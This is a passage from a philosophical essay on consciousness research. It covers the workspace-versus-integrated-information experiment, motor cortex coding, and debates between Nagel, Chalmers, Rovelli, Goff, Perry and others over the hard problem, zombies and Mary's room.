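The missing second burst was the worst result for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded the predicted pattern, although the same analysis found it at ten electrodes elsewhere. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony, but this evidence was weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas. A different measure, which the team had not chosen in advance, found brief links between the front and the back of the brain, as the workspace theory predicts.

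Both sides had agreed that finding where brain activity reveals what someone sees would not be a critical test of integrated information theory. The theory is about the information a network has for itself, "from the intrinsic perspective", whereas the experiment measured what an outside observer could decode. The theory makes consciousness relative to a physical system in one sense, but it is supposed to hold for every network, and anyone can state it. The experiment didn't test the theory's mathematics, so supporters could keep the mathematics and change their minds about where in the brain consciousness is.

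Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and let supporters of each theory add their own interpretations. In September 2023, after the team had presented early results, 124 outside researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, think theories of consciousness are unlikely to converge. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed, and that the more important lesson concerns how researchers measure consciousness. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

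The collaboration corrected much of the bias that Yaron's team had found. Researchers who expected different results now accept the same ones, and they all understand "no prefrontal electrode recorded both bursts" in the same way. They still disagree about how much a failed prediction should count against a theory. But this happens in every science because, as Quine argued, usually only a large block of theory has testable consequences.

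Agreeing on a better experiment can't remove one limit on the evidence. To check that participants had been conscious of the pictures that didn't matter for the task, the team gave people a surprise memory test in a separate experiment. Such a test can't detect an experience that someone had and forgot, which is the problem Dennett described with the hidden word. Every measure of consciousness ultimately depends on what people can report or remember, and nobody has an independent way to check the measure. All researchers share this limit, but it doesn't make their claims about consciousness true for some of them and false for others.

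### One brain area, two descriptions

Scientists can also disagree about how to describe brain activity when nobody's experience is in question. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has discussed the example of the motor cortex, an area that helps to control movement. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues found that many of its cells in monkeys fire fastest when the arm reaches in a particular direction. If θ is the direction of the reach, measured anticlockwise from the right, an idealised cell that prefers rightward reaches might fire at

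20 + 15 cos θ

times per second. That is 35 for a reach to the right, 5 for one to the left, and 20 for one straight up or straight down. A second cell, which prefers upward reaches, might fire at 20 + 15 sin θ. If the first cell fires at 27.5 and the second at 33, then cos θ is 0.5 and sin θ is about 0.87, so the arm is reaching at 60 degrees. On this view, the cells represent the direction of movement in a code.

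Many researchers now prefer to ask how activity in the motor cortex arises (Simons Foundation, 2021). They treat the motor cortex as a dynamical system, whose present state largely determines its next one. Another part of the brain could send it a short, simple signal about where the arm should go, and the interactions between its cells would produce the long sequence of activity needed to move the arm.

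The two idealised cells can also illustrate this. Let x and y be their firing rates, each minus 20 and then divided by 15. Suppose that every tenth of a second, the new x is the old −y and the new y is the old x. A starting signal of (1, 0) then produces (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) without further input.

If the starting signal is (cos θ, sin θ), both descriptions are true of the same cells. The first cell first fires fastest for rightward reaches. A tenth of a second later its x is −sin θ, which is largest for downward reaches, and after another tenth it fires fastest for leftward ones. Real cells in the motor cortex also often change their preferred direction during a movement. So it is correct to say which direction the cell's activity indicates at any given moment, but wrong to give it one label for the whole reach. The dynamical rule explains why the label changes, but it doesn't specify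 where the arm is going, which an engineer building a prosthetic arm needs to know.

The statements "the cell's activity at the start indicates the direction of the reach" and "each state produces the next by this rule" can therefore both be true. A conflict arises only if someone adds that the cell's job is to stand for one direction, a claim that further experiments could provide evidence against.

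*The Brain Abstracted* (Chirimuuta 2024) draws the more radical conclusion that we should not assume the patterns in scientists' models exist in the brain independently of the scientists' work. The brain is so complicated and changes so much that "a range of simplifications" is the best we can get, in the words of a review of the book, *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*. Chirimuuta's position, which she calls haptic realism after the sense of touch, is related to perspectival realism. Someone picking a peach holds it differently from someone checking whether it is ripe, and so learns something different about it. Similarly, scientists with different aims act on the brain and simplify it in different ways.

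Much of this is convincing. It explains why an engineer and a physiologist might each be right to ignore what the other studies. But a simplified model is either incomplete or partly false. If it leaves out how a cell's preference changes, another model can include that change. If it implies that the preference never changes, it is wrong for the engineer too, although the error may be too small to matter to her.

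The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted* reports an objection to the claim that philosophers can stay neutral about what the brain is like in itself. Constantinou and colleagues point out that haptic realism relies on scientists interacting with brains, and that this interaction must either depend on minds or not. If it doesn't, at least one fact about brains is not relative to anyone's way of studying them. Chirimuuta could answer that the brain responds to whatever scientists do to it, and that a cell in a dish behaves differently from the same cell in a living animal. That is true, but a scientist who has studied cells in only one of these settings can still accept the findings from both.

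## Does the difference between first-person and third-person views explain away the hard problem of consciousness?

Even if researchers settled their disagreement about the prefrontal cortex and agreed on which brain activity goes with seeing a face, some philosophers think a harder question would remain: why does any experience go with that activity? Rovelli thinks this question comes from a mistake about points of view, and that people who avoid the mistake have nothing left over to explain.

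### What it is like to be a bat

Nagel's 1974 article *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* strongly influenced the modern debate. He proposed that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. He chose bats because few people doubt that mammals have experiences, yet many bats navigate by making high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in her mouth at dusk. But that tells her at most what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, and Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

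His argument is about explanation:

1. Only someone who can take up a creature's point of view, or imagine it, fully understands what that creature's experiences are like.
2. Scientists explain physical things by leaving particular points of view behind. Martians without eyes could learn what lightning is, because there is more to lightning than how it looks.
3. With an experience, how it seems to the creature is the very thing we want to understand. A scientist who leaves the creature's point of view behind therefore gets further from the experience, not closer to it.
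4. So we have no reason to expect that the method that worked for lightning will work for experience.

Nagel thought that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, might well be true, but that nobody yet understood how it could be, just as an early Greek philosopher would not have understood the statement that matter is energy. In his 1979 lectures, he suggested that people might learn to describe the structure of a sense they lack by observing creatures that have it. He still expected even a complete description to leave something out, such as exactly how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach.

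### The hard problem

In a 1994 talk in Tucson, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems are about how the brain does things such as telling colours apart, directing attention or reporting what someone sees. They may take a very long time to solve, but scientists know that a solution would be a mechanism that performs the task. The hard problem is why experience accompanies these processes at all. Chalmers argued that physical theories describe structures and how they change, and that such descriptions imply only further facts about structure and change. A physical theory could therefore account for everything a person does and says without explaining why she feels anything.

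In a note quoted in the Philosophy Forum thread *first vs third person wheres the mystery*, Chalmers also reduced the mind-body problem to the question "What is the first person, and how is it possible?" He predicted that he and his opponents would feel they were talking past each other.

Some of those opponents compare consciousness with life. Biologists gave up the idea of a vital force as they learned how organisms work. Figs in Winter's *The Hard Problem is a category mistake* (2026) takes up this comparison. Chalmers had already answered it by pointing out that vitalists doubted whether a physical mechanism could *do* things like grow and reproduce, so biologists refuted them by finding mechanisms that do. He thinks experience is not another thing the brain does, so explaining what the brain does will not be enough to explain it.

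Rovelli complains that nobody can know now what we would understand if we came to understand the brain. This is a fair warning against overconfidence. But Chalmers offers a reason why theories of a certain form cannot succeed, rather than simply guessing about future science, and his critics have to say what is wrong with that reason.

### One process from two sides

Rovelli tried to do so in his essay of May 2026. In steps, his argument runs:

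1. Everyone who describes the world is part of it, so no description comes from outside (the embeddedness argument).
2. A neuroscientist's account of a brain process is therefore an account from one perspective. The brain in which the process happens has another.
3. The process affects that brain differently from the way it affects an onlooker, so we should expect it to appear differently to each.
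4. Two appearances of one process are not evidence of two kinds of reality.
5. Experience seems to be missing from the scientific account only if we mistake that account for a direct picture of the world from outside.
6. So there is no gap to explain, and no hard problem.

The fourth step is right. The same Sun was 24.5° above the horizon in Reykjavík and 3.3° above it off Spain. But an astronomer who knows the two positions and times can work out one record from the other, while nobody can work out from a brain recording alone what red looks like to the person in the scanner. Rovelli calls the difference between the two accounts of the brain "a normal perspectival difference", but in the normal cases we can explain why a thing appears as it does from each position, and Chalmers is asking for that explanation in the case of the brain. Chalmers expects rules linking brain processes to experiences,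 but he would treat them as additional basic laws of nature, whereas Rovelli needs them to follow from the science of the brain.

He replies that "red" is just our name for the process we go through when we see or remember the colour, and that we no more have to explain why red looks red than why a cat looks like a cat. This addresses whether the name is correct, but not why the process should look like anything from the inside. The comparison is also doubtful, since zoologists can explain a good deal about why cats look the way they do.

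Covoni and Rovelli make a point similar to the fifth step in proposition 5.7.1.2 of the *Tractatus*, where they write that the first-person perspective is not the mysterious one: "It is the absolute third-person perspective that is non-existing." But Chalmers doesn't need an absolute third-person perspective to pose the hard problem. A neuroscientist who agrees that her account is one perspective among many can still wonder why the activity she is recording is an experience for somebody.

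Nearby propositions contain a different diagnosis, that every perspective is also a physical fact for other perspectives, so all facts are physical. That would refute Chalmers's conclusion, but it is ordinary physicalism, which people who believe in a view from nowhere can also accept. Covoni and Rovelli object that defenders of the hard problem assume, rather than observe, that some facts are non-physical. The same objection applies equally to physicalism, because nobody has observed that all facts are physical.

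Rovelli also thinks that so many people take the hard problem seriously because they are afraid of losing their transcendent souls, and he compares them to those who could not bear to share ancestors with donkeys. Mind Matters (2026), in a critical response, singled out his treatment of Chalmers and others who pursue the problem. Fear of losing the soul may well motivate some people, but neither Nagel's argument nor Chalmers's mentions an immortal soul, and having a motive for a belief doesn't make the belief false.

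### Two kinds of incompleteness

Nagel and Rovelli agree that no objective account of the world is complete, but they draw opposite conclusions. Rovelli holds that every account is approximate and leaves things out. He is sure that his bicycle obeys the laws of particle physics, but when it breaks down he takes it to a mechanic. On this view, it is not alarming that accounts of the brain leave out what experience is like.

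Nagel is concerned specifically with the omission of what an experience is like for the creature that has it. A hiker's map leaves out rock types, but a geologist can add them. A description of a cockroach leaves out how scrambled eggs taste to the cockroach, and nobody could add that in the same way. The incompleteness of all accounts can't explain this difference, because most omissions can be filled in, as the rock types can.

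Nagel considered whether quantum theory might help. Some physicists believed that nobody could state the theory without referring to an observer, but he noted that such an observer need not belong to any species to which things look and feel a particular way. He concluded that "an independent problem about the mind" remains whether or not physics has to include points of view. His 1979 argument is still a good reason to doubt that relative facts could explain experience.

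Nagel's statement that reality is not just objective reality may mean only that we can't understand everything objectively. Rovelli could accept this and still say that we understand a single process in two ways. He and Nagel would then disagree mainly about whether a physicalist has to explain why we can understand the process in both ways.

### Can zombies defeat themselves?

Chalmers's best-known argument is about zombies, beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. A zombie winces and says "That hurts", but feels nothing. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a being without contradiction, and that it is therefore logically possible. If every physical fact could be the same without any experience, then experience is something beyond the physical facts.

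Rovelli replies that the argument defeats itself. Applied to a woman and her zombie twin, his reasoning is:

1. The zombie's brain works exactly like the woman's, so it is just as convinced as she is that it has experiences.
2. When the woman looks into her own mind, physical processes in her brain convince her that she has experiences.
3. The same processes convince the zombie, and the zombie is wrong.
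4. So the fact that she is convinced gives her no reason to believe that she has the non-physical experience Chalmers describes.

Chalmers himself had discussed this difficulty in 1996, calling it the "paradox of phenomenal judgment". He denies that the last step follows. Brain processes may cause the woman's belief, but he thinks her experience justifies it, and the zombie has none. The philosopher Philip Goff argues similarly in *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to critics including Rovelli. Goff holds that our knowledge that we have experiences is more certain than our knowledge of any empirical fact.

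If a car's fuel gauge is stuck at "full", a driver who relies on it does not know that the tank is full, even when it is. Rovelli in effect treats introspection as a gauge that would give the same reading with or without experience. Chalmers can answer that the woman doesn't need a gauge, because the experience itself is her evidence. This answer is consistent, so the idea of zombies is not quite self-defeating. But the idea has the uncomfortable consequence that a zombie twin of Chalmers would have written the same books about consciousness for the same physical reasons, which makes it look as if experience played no part in writing the real ones.

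Rovelli adds that his own zombie twin would be exactly like him, "including in experience". Chalmers agrees about the actual world. He thinks the laws of nature ensure that any physical duplicate of a conscious person is conscious too, and claims only that the laws could have been different. Rovelli's stronger point is that the zombie argument convinces only people who already think of experience as something extra. A physicalist who believes that pain is a brain process will say that a zombie with that process would be in pain, and that anyone who seems to conceive of a zombie without pain has not conceived of it in enough detail.

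### The gods who know everything

The philosopher David Lewis described a case in 1979 that favours Rovelli's side. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. But neither knows which of the two he is. They are like Perry's lost campers, except that they have a complete description of their world instead of a guidebook.

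If one of the gods discovers that he is the one on the tallest mountain, he learns something that matters to him, even though his earlier account of the world was already complete. So someone can know every fact about the world and still have something to learn. If a complete physical account would not tell me something, that does not by itself show that it is not a physical fact.

Perry and Ismael have used gaps of this kind to explain the first-person view without adding any facts to the world, Ismael in *The Situated Self* (2006) and Perry in a 2001 book on knowledge and consciousness. A "you are here" mark connects a map to the person holding it without standing for an extra landmark. On their view, the first person is likewise special because of how a thinker is connected to the facts. Covoni and Rovelli cite Ismael's book both for their account of the self and for their idea that each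 perspective breaks the circle of explanation indexically.

### What does Mary learn?

In 1982, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described the hardest case for this strategy. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and a black-and-white screen. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns what red looks like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

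Perry answers that Mary gains a new belief about something she already knew about. When she sees the tomato, she thinks, "So *this* is what it's like to see red." According to Perry, "this" refers to a state of her own brain, which she had read all about in her room under some scientific name. Her discovery is like his in the supermarket, when he realised that the shopper with the torn sack was himself.

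Chalmers replies that the two gaps close in different ways. Anyone can end the god's ignorance by telling him, "You are the one on the tallest mountain." Mary can have all the information of this kind while still in her room, including who and where she is, what time it is and which of the brains in her charts is her own, without knowing what red looks like.

Outsiders make the difference even clearer. A third god who knew every fact, and knew his own place in the world, would learn nothing new from the first god's discovery. But a colleague of Mary's who has never been able to see colours may know every physical fact about Mary, and know who and where she herself is, and still not know what Mary learned when she saw the tomato. Goff uses a colour-blind neuroscientist to make a similar point.

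Perry can respond that Mary's ignorance is not about place or time. A person can think of an experience as "this" only while having or remembering it, just as a hiker can point to the lake only after reaching it. That would explain why lectures can't help Mary. Lewis noticed that lectures about *non-physical* things wouldn't help her either, which suggests that the trouble is with lectures rather than physics. But he didn't treat Mary as another of his ignorant gods. He thought she gains no information when she leaves the room, only the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red.

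A variation by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates two discoveries that Mary makes at once in Jackson's story. Suppose that before Mary sees a tomato, she spends an hour in a room with unlabelled patches of colour on the walls. She now knows what the red patch looks like, but not that its colour is the one people call red. When she then sees a tomato, she realises that it is the same colour as the patch. This second discovery is much like the god's, because she finds out which of the things she already knew about is which. Her first discovery, in the room, is different because the experience itself was new to her.

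A defender of Perry therefore has to say that being in a brain state can give someone a special way of thinking about that state. This is plausible and requires no non-physical facts. But it is strange that seeing red gives Mary such a rich way of thinking about her state, when being on a mountain gives the god only the bare thought that he is there. Explaining this difference looks much like the hard problem again.

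Rovelli faces a version of the same difficulty. He writes that we arrive at mental life "by subtraction from a complete physical account", keeping only what is salient. Mary has a complete physical account of people who see red, so if subtraction were enough, she could arrive at their experience without leaving her room. Rovelli would presumably say that she can, and that she merely has not undergone the process she is describing. But then someone who has undergone the process can know something about it that she can't learn by subtraction.

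### The thermometer's point of view

In relational physics, everything has a perspective. Ismael and Price's examples are a thermometer, a detector, a brain and a particle. They conclude that the private world of experience disappears along with the public world of objects, since people distinguished the two only because they believed in a reality independent of perspective.

A thermometer in a cup of tea has a perspective on the tea, in the sense that its reading correlates with the tea's temperature. Someone who looks at the thermometer has a different perspective on the same process. Every step of Rovelli's argument about the brain, up to the claim that a process appears differently from different perspectives, also applies to the thermometer. Yet hardly anyone thinks the thermometer feels warm. So a difference between perspectives can't explain why brains have experiences.

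Goff made this objection to an earlier version of Rovelli's argument. He pointed out that "perspective" has two meanings. To say that a person has a perspective often means that there is something it is like to be her. In relational quantum mechanics, to say that systems have perspectives means that physicists can apply the theory to them only in relation to each other. A system can have a perspective in the second sense without one in the first. Goff did not think Rovelli would deny this, and he seems to be right, because Covoni and Rovelli insist that perspectives in general have nothing to do with mental capacities.

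One could avoid the objection by accepting that thermometers, or at least their particles, do have experiences. Goff is a panpsychist, who believes that physical properties such as charge are forms of consciousness. Rovelli is not, and describes subjectivity as "just a special case of a perspective". His essay doesn't specify what makes the case special. He could leave that to neuroscientists, as he leaves thunderstorms to meteorologists. But then the explanation would come from their findings, and the fact that everything has a perspective would add little to it.

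Goff thinks there is also a second hard problem, about the qualities of experience. Physicists describe the world in numbers and causal structures. They can state where a shade of red lies on scales of hue, lightness and saturation, but this does not convey its redness. Goff infers that physical science cannot explain redness either, because explaining it would require stating it first. This inference is too quick, because the language of physics also has no word for "now", and people don't usually conclude from this that the present moment is non-physical. Goff needs the further claim that redness is unlike "now", and the thought experiment about Mary supports that claim better than the limits of physical vocabulary do.

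### What would make a perspective conscious?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *The New Tractatus Program*, accept most of what Covoni and Rovelli write about physics but think the word "perspective" risks explaining nothing. They distinguish physical perspectives, which consist of interactions and correlations, from the perspectives of knowers, organisms and conscious beings. In their view, every conscious perspective is a physical one, but not the other way round. The programme they assess includes an earlier text of their own, which proposes that a conscious perspective must also have parts that work together, last long enough to form a present, and make what it registers available for memory, for controlling action and sometimes for report.

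They also suggest a rough measure of how well the parts work together. It compares how much the present state of the whole system reveals about its later state with how much each part reveals about its own later state:

C = I(whole now; whole later) − the sum of I(part now; same part later),

where I is the information that the first item gives about the second. Suppose two boxes each contain a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails. If the coins stay where they are, the whole carries 2 bits of information about its own future and each box carries 1, so C is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. If a machine swaps the coins every minute, the whole still carries 2 bits, but neither box reveals anything about what it will contain next. C is then 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

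Nobody would call the boxes conscious, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the measure can be positive for reasons unrelated to consciousness. They admit that their other conditions are not sufficient either, since immune systems, markets and thermostats with memories may meet many of them. They also warn that their programme could dissolve the hard problem too quickly, because the problem marks a real gap between what a system can access or report and how things appear to it. Their conditions help researchers decide where to look for consciousness, which matters for research that relies on reports, but they don't explain why a system that meets them should feel anything.

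### A theory of relativity for minds

Lahav and Neemeh (2022), in *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness*, tried to give the comparison with physics some mathematical content. They propose that a system has or lacks experience only relative to an observer, just as a passenger is at rest only relative to the train. Their observers are "cognitive frames of reference", which depend on how a system processes information. They argue as follows:

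1. Alice is a conscious woman, and ALICE is an artificial system with the same representations and dynamics. We suppose that ALICE is a zombie.
2. Alice and ALICE give the same reports and make the same judgements about their own experiences, so no measurement they make of themselves distinguishes them.
3. According to the principle of relativity, the same laws of nature hold for observers whose measurements all agree.
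4. Experience is part of physics, in a sense broad enough to include elements that physicists have not discovered.
5. So if Alice has experiences, ALICE has them too, and is not a zombie after all.

If this is right, every system that makes such judgements is conscious, and a thermometer, which makes none, is not. The theory also offers an explanation of why experience seems private. When Alice sees an apple, the parts of her brain that think and speak use its representation directly. Bob can reach that representation only through his senses, so he finds a pattern of firing cells. Alice would find the same pattern if she looked at a scan of her own brain.

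This last part is a sensible explanation of why brains look different from outside, and Rovelli could adopt it. The argument about ALICE is weaker. If Alice's experience is one of the things she measures, then a zombie would not get the same results, and the second step assumes what Lahav and Neemeh want to prove. If her experience is not one of those things, then their agreement about everything else does not settle whether they differ in experience. The laws of nature may also be the same for both without having the same effects. The laws of magnetism hold for an iron bar and for a wooden bar painted to look like it, but only the iron becomes a magnet. Perhaps brains are like the iron, and a law connects experience with living cells.

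The comparison with speed raises another problem. Lahav and Neemeh say that Bob has no experience relative to Alice, since she finds only brain activity when she examines him. But failing to observe his headache is not the same as finding that he has none, and she may well believe that he has one. Everyone can agree that the passenger is at rest relative to the train. In the same way, if Bob has a headache from his own perspective, it is a fact for Alice too that he has one.

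The theory also lacks much of what it was supposed to provide. Lahav and Neemeh list its predictions and the necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness among their unanswered questions. Which things are conscious under the theory depends on what counts as a judgement about experience. If such a judgement requires a concept of experience, bats and babies may not be conscious. If representing the colour of an apple is enough, as one of their examples suggests, a fruit-sorting machine comes close to qualifying as conscious, unless consciousness also requires the memory, emotions and sense of self in their model.

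*Evaluating the biological relevance of the relativistic theory of consciousness* (Kromer, August 2026) criticises the theory for ignoring the body. Kromer believes that an organism can be aware of itself only if it compares sensations from its body with those from its surroundings. He also asks how anyone could move from one frame of reference to another in practice. Someone would have to read the relevant pattern from Alice's brain and put it into Bob's, where the cells are connected differently and Bob's memories would alter the result. A computer could apply the equations to the pattern, but it is unclear who would then have the experience.

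Lahav and Neemeh had already conceded that no such change is possible with present technology, and a theory can be true without being useful. Kromer himself finds it reasonable that the two perspectives describe the same reality. But his question points to a flaw in the comparison with physics. According to the equation that is supposed to convert one frame into another, a system uses a representation directly if the representation belongs to it and is located inside it, and otherwise has to go through its senses. Bob cannot use this equation to calculate what Alice's happiness is like from her brain activity. Karl could work out Ann's 13 seconds without changing his own speed, but Bob would have to acquire Alice's way of processing information, which amounts to having her experience himself.
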